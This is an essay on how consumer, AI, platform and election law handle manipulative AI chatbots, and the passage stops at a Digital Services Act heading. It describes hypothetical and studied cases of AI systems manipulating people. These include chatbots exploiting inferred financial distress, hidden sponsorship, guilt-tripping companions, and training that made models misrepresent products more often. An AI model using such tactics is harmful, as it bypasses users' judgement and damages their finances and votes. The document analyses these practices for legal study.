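# How the law treats manipulative AI in commerce and in politics

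## The question and the kinds of law that bear on it

Manipulative AI systems change what people believe or do by getting around their judgement. Companies can use them to sell and political campaigns can use them to win votes, often with the same technique, but different laws apply to each. These laws differ in who the regulator is, what it has to prove and how large the penalty can be. It is an open question whether a single definition of manipulation could cover both settings, and whether anyone could enforce it.

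Imagine two chatbots that run on the same language model. A lender uses the first on its website to sell a short-term loan at very high interest. A political campaign uses the second to text voters before an election. Late one evening, the same person talks to both. In each chat, the model infers from the hour, the person's wording and a remark about the landlord that this person is behind on the rent, anxious and resentful of banks, though neither chatbot has asked about income or mood. The loan chatbot presents the loan as a way to sleep tonight. The campaign chatbot presents its candidate as the only one who has ever worried about rent, and the rival as a friend of the banks.

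Both examples are close to current practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that many companies are starting to place sponsored content in AI chats or to run AI sales agents on their websites. Campaigns reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of the United States and the United Kingdom, participants imagined a chatbot much like the one in the second example, which would adapt its arguments to what they revealed about their views and concerns.

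### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion, in the ordinary sense, is any attempt to change someone's beliefs or actions through communication. A doctor who explains why a patient should stop smoking is persuading, and so is a shoe company that advertises. Deception means causing a false belief, either by saying something false or by presenting true statements misleadingly. A lender can deceive by quoting the wrong rate, or by printing the correct monthly rate where borrowers expect the yearly one.

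Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by weakening or bypassing a person's ability to decide for themselves, though scholars dispute the exact definition. Bengio and colleagues report that experts often contrast it with honest argument that leads people to endorse a new belief for themselves, and that researchers disagree about the boundary between the two.

Much deception is also manipulation, since people who have the facts wrong cannot weigh them properly. But manipulation does not require a falsehood. A loan chatbot can keep a frightened person talking until two in the morning, and only then make its offer, without saying anything false. The difference matters in court because a judge can compare a quoted rate with the contract, but no document records how far a conversation weakened someone's judgement.

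Profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer a person's traits, interests or likely behaviour, as both chatbots did with the overdue rent. A deepfake is an image, sound or video that AI has made or altered and that falsely appears to show a real person or event. Deceptive design, also known as a dark pattern, means building an interface to push users into choices they would not otherwise make. A common example is a large green "accept" button next to a "refuse" option in small grey type.

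### What AI adds

Salespeople and canvassers persuaded, deceived and manipulated people long before language models existed. One change is that software can now hold the conversation, and it replies quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues set AI systems against elite competitive debaters in text conversations about British policy. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second. The AI also changed more minds, but when the researchers held it to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell to zero. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can put into a conversation.

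Tailoring a message to one person used to require data gathered beforehand. A language model can infer a good deal about someone from ordinary conversation. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the recent Reddit comments of about 2,000 American partisans. Using only comments on subjects other than politics, the model distinguished Republicans from Democrats with a score of about 0.80, on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfection 1. On a debating website, it scored about 0.69. But Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on whether personalised messages work better mixed. Some studies find a gain of about three percentage points, and others find little or none.

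Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, while one chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once for far less. But the text still has to reach people, and Bengio and colleagues point out that distributing it often costs more than writing it. Results outside the laboratory may also be weaker, as in the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

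For lawyers, the strangest addition is persuasion that nobody planned. A developer who trains a model to write winning messages may unintentionally train it to lie. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instructed two small open models to stay truthful and trained them to win over simulated customers and voters. These AI personas read two competing messages, commented on them and picked one. After learning from those choices and comments, one of the models beat its untrained version in about 56% of sales contests and 55% of election contests. Training also raised the share of its sales pitches that misrepresented the product from 2.28% to 2.60%, and the share of its campaign messages that contained disinformation from 5.08% to 6.41%.

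These increases are small, especially the one in sales, and no real voters took part. Still, the same procedure pushed the same model in the same direction in both settings, without anyone asking for it. Bengio and colleagues raise a related worry that training ordinary chatbots on users' approval may reward them for manipulating those users. Any law that depends on what a seller or candidate intended will be hard to apply to a technique that neither of them chose or knew about.

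### Four bodies of law

Consumer protection law protects people's ability to make informed decisions when they deal with a business. It applies to commercial practices, meaning a trader's conduct in connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. National authorities and courts enforce the EU's version, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (Directive 2005/29/EC). In the United States, the main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alongside the state attorneys general. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) protects health, safety and fundamental rights. It applies when someone supplies or uses an AI system in the EU, with exceptions such as military and purely private use. National market surveillance authorities enforce its bans and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Future of Privacy Forum,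 *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). Platform law, chiefly the EU's Digital Services Act (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065), protects the users of services that store and spread other people's content. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms, and national coordinators supervise the rest. Election law protects the fairness of the vote and voters' ability to see who is trying to influence them. It applies when a message is political or a campaign pays for it. National authorities enforce the EU's Political Advertising Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2024/900), while the Federal Election Commission and the states enforce election law in the United States.

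Consumer law covers the loan chatbot because a trader runs it. It generally does not cover the campaign chatbot, because a party asking for votes is not selling anything, so election law applies instead. Platform law applies if the chat happens on a social network that carries the lender's messages, but not if it happens on the lender's own website. The AI Act covers both chatbots. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, starting with harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, with no distinction there between selling and campaigning. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, says in *Prohibited practices* that the aim is to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". Data protection law applies in all these areas. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation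 (GDPR) requires fairness in all handling of personal data, including profiling.

One of these boundaries may soon change, because in November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The Digital Services Act already bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate, but only for platforms. The proposal would extend similar wording to every trader with an online interface, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) describes the proposal as targeting unfair commercial practices online, so a campaign that only seeks votes would not be covered. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take a position.

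Even a single law can have several enforcers. In February 2026, Ireland published a bill to put the AI Act into effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, under the bill the central bank would police the banned practices in financial services, while the media regulator would handle some of those on online platforms and the data protection commission others. Different regulators could therefore oversee the two chatbots under the same article.

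Election law is even more scattered. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) points out that the EU can regulate personal data and elections to the European Parliament but has no specific power over national elections, so much of the law on national campaigns comes from the member states. American states have written their own rules on AI in elections, and *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) documents how much they differ. Oregon's statute concerns AI content that gives a reasonable person a materially different impression from the unaltered original. Wisconsin's covers communications about political or social issues that aim to influence an election, and is not explicitly about deception.

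Commercial speech proposes a sale. Legislatures may restrict it fairly freely when it misleads, because buyers need reliable facts and sellers are well placed to know them. Political speech concerns who should govern and how. Courts protect it much more strongly, above all in the United States, partly because the officials who would write the restrictions are often candidates themselves.

Harm from a bad loan is also easier to prove and remedy than harm from a manipulated vote. The borrower loses money, and can sometimes cancel the loan or win compensation. A vote is secret and can't be taken back, and it is hard to say how a manipulated vote harms the person who cast it. Even proof that a chatbot changed someone's opinion would not show that it changed their vote. In experiments with 14,779 people, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable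 effects on behaviour such as signing real petitions, but no evidence that these were correlated with effects on attitudes.

### Seven techniques in two settings

Either chatbot could use any of the techniques below. The examples are invented.

| Technique | In the loan chat | In the campaign chat |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim | "No fees", for a loan with a 4% arrangement fee | A statement that the rival voted to cut pensions, when no such vote took place |
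| A false or hidden identity, including deepfakes | A chatbot posing as a human debt adviser | A voice message in which a deepfake of the rival quits the race |
| A hidden sponsor | An "independent" loan finder that takes the lender's money | A "neutral" voting guide that takes the campaign's money |
| Tailoring to inferred traits | An offer timed for the night before rent is due, based on a guess that the user is short of money | A message about burglaries, based on a guess that the user lives alone and is afraid |
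| Emotional pressure on an attached user | A companion chatbot, after months of daily talk, acting hurt when the user hesitates to borrow | The same companion acting disappointed when the user leans towards the rival |
| False urgency or a pre-ticked choice | A countdown on an offer that never expires, or payment insurance with the box already ticked | A "last chance tonight" appeal with no real deadline, or a donation form already set to repeat monthly |
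| A large volume of accurate but selective claims | Thirty true statements about speed and convenience, none about the total cost | Thirty true statements about the candidate's record, none about the votes this user would dislike |

The techniques overlap in practice. A paid recommendation can also draw on inferred traits, and a companion app can set false deadlines. The techniques differ in how much they depend on falsehood. False claims depend on it entirely, while tailoring can work without it, and selective claims can mislead even when each one is accurate.

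They also differ in how easily people can notice them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles had a hidden sponsor. When a search engine placed those titles near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. When a chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four people in that group reported noticing any bias.

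## What philosophers and AI researchers mean by manipulation

A law against manipulation can define it by process, intent or outcome. A process definition describes how the influence works on a person, for instance by staying hidden. An intent definition describes what the influencer is trying to do, and an outcome definition describes what follows, such as a changed decision or a loss of money. Most accounts mix these elements. The mix matters in practice because a regulator can identify the process from a chat log, but rarely the intention.

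### Concealment and reflection

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition of manipulation by process, as hidden influence on another person's decision-making, and distinguishes it from persuasion and coercion. A persuader offers reasons or incentives that the other person can weigh. A coercer removes every acceptable option but one, yet the victim still understands the situation and makes the choice. A manipulator interferes with the person's process of choosing. An influence can count as hidden even when people know it exists, if they don't know how it works. For example, a manager who threatens to sack her staff when she has no power to do so manipulates them, because they know she is pressuring them but not that the threat is empty. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness and often target a particular person, but the definition requires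 only that the influence be hidden.

Both chatbots from the opening example fit this definition. The borrower knows that the lender's chatbot is there to sell loans, but not that its pitch about sleep is based on a guess about unpaid rent. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Uber sent drivers messages urging them to keep working. They do not class the messages as manipulative, because drivers could see what they were for. The messages would be manipulative if Uber secretly timed them to when drivers' bills were due. By the same reasoning, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that by its own account targeted voters' "inner demons", was manipulative because voters had little chance of knowing that the firm had tailored its adverts to them.

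Suppose that the loan chatbot tells the user its guess about the rent and says it will keep raising the subject until the user decides. It no longer hides anything, but a frightened person may still sign. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation. If the target cannot resist open pressure, they call it coercion, and if the target could resist but gives in, they hold that the target has simply acted on bad reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that people ordinarily count nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as manipulation, although these are easy to notice. A companion chatbot that acts hurt when its user hesitates over a loan, or leans towards a candidate other than the one it promotes, is openly guilt-tripping the user.

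In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) define AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. When their interface exposed a chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, users' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective. This supports the emphasis on concealment, although the interface also explained how each tactic worked, which most disclosures don't do.

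Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped to coin the term "nudge", doubts that concealment can be the test for manipulation, because it is unclear how much an influencer has to reveal. For example, it is unclear whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues reply that people get by on reliable assumptions. Smokers can guess who put the pictures there and why, and would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to push them from smoking to drinking. This reply has an awkward implication for chatbots, because a practice could become less manipulative just by becoming common. Few people may yet assume that software can guess their finances from a late-night chat, but once everyone assumes it, the practice is no longer hidden.

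Sunstein's definition, which Susser and colleagues quote from a 2016 book, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection. It covers the companion's guilt trip and allows for degrees, but it has a difficulty, because deciding what is sufficient requires a value judgement. Sunstein accepts that hidden manipulation might be justified to save a kidnapping victim. Susser and colleagues point out that if the trick is justified, it presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it should have, so the definition no longer counts it as manipulation. The two chatbots raise the same difficulty. One can say roughly what a borrower needs to think about before signing, starting with the total cost, but it is much harder to say how far a campaign slogan should engage a voter's capacity for reflection.

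According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein now doubts, in *Manipulation* (2025), that any precise definition captures the everyday concept, and argues that a legal right against some forms of manipulation needs only an approximate one. Lawmakers can then choose which forms the law should cover without settling what they all have in common.

### What the influencer believes

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle defines manipulation by the influencer's intention. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person's attention should go to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters. An influencer acts manipulatively by trying to move someone's levers away from what the influencer considers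 the ideal settings. Noggle models this on lying, where a person who asserts something they believe is false is lying even if it is true.

This account deals well with true but misleading statements. Noggle's examples include charity collectors who fail to mention that most of the money goes on overheads. A chatbot does something similar if it offers thirty true statements about a loan's speed and none about its cost, or lists only those of a politician's votes that the user will like. In each case someone has steered attention away from what they know to be relevant.

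Noggle's 1996 test also separates acceptable emotional appeals from manipulative ones, as any account of manipulation in politics must. Under this test, it is not manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) contrasts Churchill's wartime speeches, which stirred people's feelings without manipulating them, with the 1964 "Daisy" advert. The advert showed a small child counting flowers, then a nuclear explosion, and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. By the 1996 test, it was manipulative if its makers thought this fear exaggerated, but not if they shared it.

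On Noggle's account, whether a message is manipulative depends on what the speaker believes. A strategist who says through a chatbot that a rival serves the banks manipulates people only if he doesn't believe it. Noggle accepts that this clears even a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear, whose fault he describes as racism. It would also clear a lender who honestly thinks that an anxious tenant needs an expensive loan. Other philosophers avoid this result by judging the target's beliefs and emotions against an objective standard, but then somebody has to apply that standard. A court could decide whether a borrower misunderstood the costs, but few people would want an official to decide how angry voters should be about rent.

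Noggle himself thinks the account is a poor basis for punishment and would rather rely on people's consciences. To establish that Smith manipulated Jones into anger, an outsider would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thought Jones already was, and what effect Smith expected to have. Noggle suspects that this difficulty partly explains why the law punishes fraud and perjury but hardly any other manipulation. In a later article, he adds that dozens of people may work on a single campaign advert, and asks whose beliefs should count.

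He has since widened the theory to cover open pressure. In his 2025 version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and acting against one's own better judgement counts as a mistake. That would include a borrower who knows that a loan is a bad idea but takes it to make a chatbot stop pressuring them. Whether pressure generally works this way is still disputed.

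### Systems that nobody told to manipulate

A language model may produce the line about sleep because similar lines closed sales in training. If so, the model may have no belief about the borrower's fear to which Noggle's test could apply. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses manipulation that no designer intended. It describes manipulation along four dimensions (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and explains why each is hard to build into a definition.

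A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues define this precisely with a causal diagram that links the system's decisions, the facts those decisions affect and the reward. If a path from decision to reward runs through some trait of the user, the system has an incentive to change that trait. For a loan chatbot rewarded for signed contracts, one path could run from its messages through the borrower's anxiety to the signature. For a campaign chatbot rewarded for pledges of support, one could run through the voter's resentment of banks. An incentive alone is weak evidence of manipulation, since training may never teach the system to act on it. Models can also learn manipulative language without such an incentive, by imitating the human writing they are trained on.

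Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition implies nothing about a mind. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If an inspector blocked the line about sleep and the chatbot found another way to raise the same fear, that would look like planning, whereas a single odd reply would look like an accident. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it is enough to count as manipulation.

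Carroll and colleagues think covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, is probably a precondition of manipulation. It is hard to measure, because asking people whether a chatbot influenced them can prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses incentives, intent and covertness to interpret the Act's reference to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but warns that covertness is only a proxy.

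Philosophers have proposed several ways to define manipulation given that software lacks intentions. One is to say that software cannot manipulate at all, but this would let a company avoid the charge of manipulation by automating its sales talk. Another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Michael Klenk, is to define manipulation as influence that is careless about whether the method gives the other person any reason to do what the influencer wants. The encyclopedia suggests a related standard for designers, who would be responsible for a manipulative algorithm if they took too little care to prevent it.

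This approach fits the two chatbots better than a search for hidden motives. Whatever its staff believed, a lender or campaign would fail a standard of care if it trained a chatbot to win people over, as El and Zou did, and never checked how the chatbot was doing it.

### Harm and changed choices

Judging a chatbot by outcomes instead of intentions is also difficult, because showing harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. People's views change all the time, often for the better, so researchers cannot treat every change as harm. Carroll and colleagues discuss attempts to estimate how a person's preferences would have shifted without the system. For the borrower, a reasonable comparison might be the cost of other ways to pay the rent. But a voter might have drifted left or right without the campaign chatbot, and treating either as the natural course is a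 political judgement.

Susser and colleagues think that manipulation need not change the outcome of a decision or make it worse. In their view, a manipulator can interfere with someone's decision about how to vote even if that person would have voted the same way anyway. They also imagine friends who know that you should not drink tonight and secretly arrange for you to see articles about calories and alcohol. Your friends have manipulated you even though you stay sober and agree that this is best.

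In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly contrasts manipulation with honest argument. On the DeepMind definition, manipulation always does harm as a process, because it fails to respect the target's reasoning. It does harm as an outcome only if it succeeds and the resulting change goes against the target's interests.

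The same framework covers finance and public policy, so it would apply to both chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measure changes in what people believe and do. More cues did not consistently come with more change, so neither measure can replace the other. The researchers call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have caused some of the change. Even with a comparison group, they could not say how much of the change was due to manipulation. Their definition of manipulation includes the word "deliberately", yet they count cues whether or not anyone instructed the model to use them.

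### What a regulator could observe

Technique is the easiest element to check. An inspector with access can read chat logs, the operator's instructions and the rewards used in training, or pose as a borrower or an undecided voter. Susser and colleagues recommend looking at "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The inspector would ask whether the operator tried to conceal the influence, whether it was meant to exploit weaknesses and how narrowly it was targeted, but would not have to prove that it worked on a particular borrower.

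Noggle argues that no list of techniques can define manipulation, because the same emotional appeal may be a trick in one conversation and good advice in another. A regulator who banned appeals to fear, for example, would also ban warnings about smoking. A list is safer if each entry combines a technique with something else an inspector can check, such as a concealed sponsor.

Disclosure also leaves a record, so a regulator can check whether a chatbot named its sponsor or told the user what it had inferred about them, but not whether the user understood this information.

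Comparing groups of people can reveal an average effect without identifying any individual who was affected. Sunstein's book opens with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether their own emotional language would change. A lender could likewise test its chatbot with and without the line about sleep. If more borrowers signed with the line, it worked, but nobody could tell which of them would have declined without it.

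Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely let outsiders study their systems, since the findings might embarrass them. They also cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that personalisation can produce so many versions of a message that a firm may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later.

Even full access would not reveal what someone privately intended or what a particular person would have chosen without the influence. Documents can provide partial evidence of intent. For example, an instruction to bring up money worries late at night shows what an operator designed, but not whether anyone there thought the worry was justified.

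### Whether politics needs its own concept

One argument for treating political manipulation as a separate concept is that people use the word "manipulation" more widely in politics. Noggle's examples include gerrymandering (redrawing electoral districts for advantage) and "wrecking amendments", which make a bill so unappealing that its own supporters vote it down. Neither tactic has to mislead anyone or play on anyone's emotions. Accounts of manipulation based on hidden influence or faulty beliefs do not easily cover these tactics, and there is little reason for consumer law to cover them.

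Political theorists also hold political speech to ideals that would seem out of place in commerce. Noggle describes Keith Dowding's proposal that speakers in a democracy should appeal only to reasons and feelings they themselves share, and should be willing to change their own minds. A politician who fears that immigrants will vote for the other party, but tells voters to fear crime, breaks the first condition. The second is not expected in commerce, where nobody thinks a lender's chatbot should be open to persuasion that the customer should not borrow. Political campaigns would often fail the second condition too, so it works better as an ideal than as a legal test.

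Susser and colleagues apply a single definition of manipulation to advertising, work and elections, because in each of them hidden influence damages a person's ability to act for reasons they can recognise as their own. But they argue that hidden influence on votes calls for a stronger response, because autonomy matters more in political decisions, where democratic institutions are supposed to reflect what citizens have decided for themselves.

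That reply assumes that manipulation is wrong because of its effect on autonomy, which some philosophers deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sophie Gibert's view that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If Gibert is correct, lawmakers would have to identify which right each chatbot infringes, and the right could be different for the loan chatbot and the campaign chatbot.

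Even if autonomy is the value at stake in both commerce and politics, that doesn't determine how much reflection is enough or which fears are reasonable. A regulator can begin to answer those questions for a loan by looking at the price and the borrower's means, but in an election they are much of what the candidates are arguing about.

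## Consumer protection rules on deceptive and unfair persuasion

Consumer law bans practices that are likely to mislead, pressure or injure buyers, without defining manipulation. Regulators can usually enforce these bans without proving the seller's intent. However, nearly all of the bans depend on a sale, so they don't cover chatbots used in political campaigns.

### Deception and unfairness in US federal law

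Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Deception and unfairness are separate grounds, and each has its own three-part test.

The FTC's deception test comes from its 1983 policy statement and first requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC gave misleading price claims and bait-and-switch selling as examples. It had also found deception where a sales representative misrepresented why he was contacting customers. A loan chatbot that introduced itself as a budgeting helper would be doing much the same.

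The second part of the test is how a reasonable consumer would understand the practice in the circumstances. If a seller targets a particular group, such as people with a terminal illness, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The third part is materiality. In a later statement on advertisements disguised as other content, the FTC (2016) described a practice as material if it is likely to affect consumers' conduct or decisions about a product or service.

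ANA (2025), a legal outline from the American advertisers' association, notes that the FTC does not have to prove actual injury. The FTC does not have to prove intent either. A lender whose chatbot promises "no fees" on a loan with a 4% arrangement fee has deceived its customers, even if the chatbot learned the claim in training and nobody at the company knew. But the line about sleeping tonight is harder to fit into this test because it may not create a false belief.

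The unfairness test is better suited to cases of pressure than the deception test. Congress codified it in 1994 at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC may call a practice unfair only if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC may consider public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision.

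The injury is usually financial. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough, although a small loss spread over many people could be. According to the statement, the second condition matters because the FTC aims to leave purchasing choices to consumers and to stop a seller who "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle to the free exercise" of their decision-making, which comes close to describing manipulation.

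In the loan chatbot example, the substantial injury could be the cost of the loan. The lender would reply that the borrower could have avoided it by closing the chat. The FTC would have a stronger response if the chatbot had secretly timed its offer to the borrower's overdue rent, since people cannot easily protect themselves from a tactic they don't know about. The lender could also argue that quick credit benefits other customers.

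For financial products, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also bans "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect their own interests when choosing or using a product. This test does not require proof of substantial injury, and it probably fits the late-night loan offer better than either part of section 5. No comparable rule applies to a shoe shop's chatbot or a political party's.

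### The FTC's 2026 proposal on steered outputs

In July 2026, the FTC proposed to treat some political slant in AI systems as consumer deception. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency's earlier work on AI mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what the technology could do. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns companies that steer a system's outputs in ways contrary to what consumers reasonably expect. A company might avoid deception by telling people truthfully what its model is designed to do.

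The FTC applies this reasoning to companies that distort outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives". But hallucinations do not raise concerns under section 5 by themselves, because the agency's proposed policy statement attributes them to technical limits rather than design choices (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*, 2026).

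The theory depends on the user being a customer of the AI company. Someone who expects neutral answers from a general-purpose chatbot but gets answers tilted towards one party has not received the product the company led them to expect. The campaign chatbot doesn't fit this theory, since voters know it belongs to a campaign and the campaign has not sold them anything.

Much of the dispute concerns state law. A presidential order directed the FTC to explain when its deception powers override state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The FTC's proposal singles out Colorado's AI law and concludes that federal law overrides it where the two conflict. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, replies that complying with a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC cannot override state laws. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* finds the proposal's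 theory of deception surprisingly aggressive for a deregulatory document, and finds little real argument in it for overriding the states.

The EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by having the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough (EFF, 2026). This objection is strongest for political answers, because a regulator needs some view of what a neutral answer would be to decide whether an answer about immigration has an ideological slant.

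### State laws on companion chatbots

Some states regulate companion chatbots, whether or not the chatbots sell anything. New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion as a system designed to "simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

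California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must regularly remind users they know are minors to take a break. An earlier draft would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique used in slot machines, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill.

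Washington State has gone further for children. Its House Bill 2225, which takes effect in January 2027, requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. These include simulating loneliness or guilt when a child wants to end a conversation, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. This is one of the few laws that name specific emotional tactics rather than depending on whether someone was misled or injured. The provision does not protect an adult whose AI companion acts hurt when they hesitate to take out a loan.

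New York and California both exempt bots that a business uses only for customer service, so their laws probably wouldn't cover the lender's chatbot, but they would cover a companion app that promotes the lender's loans. Neither law's definition of a companion requires it to promote a product, so a companion that promotes a candidate would have the same duties. Those duties are mainly disclosure and safety measures, so a companion that has reminded its user that it is software can still express disappointment about how they plan to vote.

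### The EU directive, step by step

The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* applies to commercial practices, meaning conduct by a trader "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product" to consumers. A trader is anyone acting for purposes relating to their trade, business, craft or profession, or acting on such a person's behalf. A consumer is an individual acting outside those purposes. Products include goods, services and digital content.

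A single conversation can be a commercial practice. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a telecoms company gave one customer wrong information about the period a bill covered. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that this could be a misleading practice even though it affected only one person and the company had not meant to mislead him. The ruling matters for chatbots because they may never give two customers the same sales pitch.

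The next step is to check any commercial practice against a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The list includes falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time, falsely posing as a consumer, and telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger if they don't buy. The last of these uses guilt, but a companion chatbot acting hurt would not match the wording unless it also claimed that its livelihood was at risk.

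A practice that is not on the list may still be misleading or aggressive. It can mislead through its overall presentation even if every fact is correct, or by leaving out information that consumers need. A lender that accurately describes a loan's speed but hides the total cost may therefore be breaking the rules. An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair people's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, with or without physical force.

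Timing and persistence help determine whether a practice is aggressive, as does exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* discusses such exploitation in connection with personalised selling. The borrower's overdue rent might qualify, but the directive also requires the trader to be aware of the misfortune. The directive was written before software could infer a customer's circumstances without any employee knowing, and its wording does not settle whether the model's inference counts as the lender's awareness.

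*Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* argues that undue influence also covers habit-forming interfaces that keep people on a service longer than they would otherwise stay. If so, a companion app could break the directive by using such an interface, even before it tries to sell the user a loan.

The last step is a general clause that covers practices the earlier steps do not catch. A practice is unfair if it falls below the standard of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. Distortion is material if it impairs consumers' ability to make an informed decision enough that they take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Court of Justice reads "transactional decision" broadly, and held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that the term includes the decision to enter a shop.

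A likely effect is enough, both here and in the rules on misleading and aggressive practices. An authority only has to show how the average consumer would probably respond, which avoids much of the difficulty of showing what one borrower would have done if the chatbot had behaved differently. If a practice foreseeably distorts the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the standard is the average member of that group. These grounds do not include a temporary shortage of money.

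### How rational the average consumer is

EU law describes the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", which seems to leave little room for the weaknesses that manipulators exploit. In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided in November 2024, the Court of Justice had to decide how far this standard allows for human error.

The case concerned an Italian lender that offered customers personal loans together with insurance policies unrelated to the loans. Italy's competition authority considered this an aggressive practice, because customers might think they could not get the loan without the insurance. An Italian court asked whether the law should treat the average consumer as fully rational or as someone with limited rationality, whose choice can depend on how an offer is framed.

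The Court kept its existing standard but accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decision-making. A bias alone does not make a practice unfair; an authority must establish that the practice was likely to distort consumers' behaviour materially in the particular situation. Offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is therefore not automatically aggressive or unfair. If an authority finds such a practice unfair, it may require the lender to leave an interval between the two contracts, provided no less restrictive measure would be equally effective.

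The ruling makes the lender's own records important, because a general finding that anxious people make worse financial decisions would not be enough to condemn the line about sleep. The lender's test results for that line would be much better evidence.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

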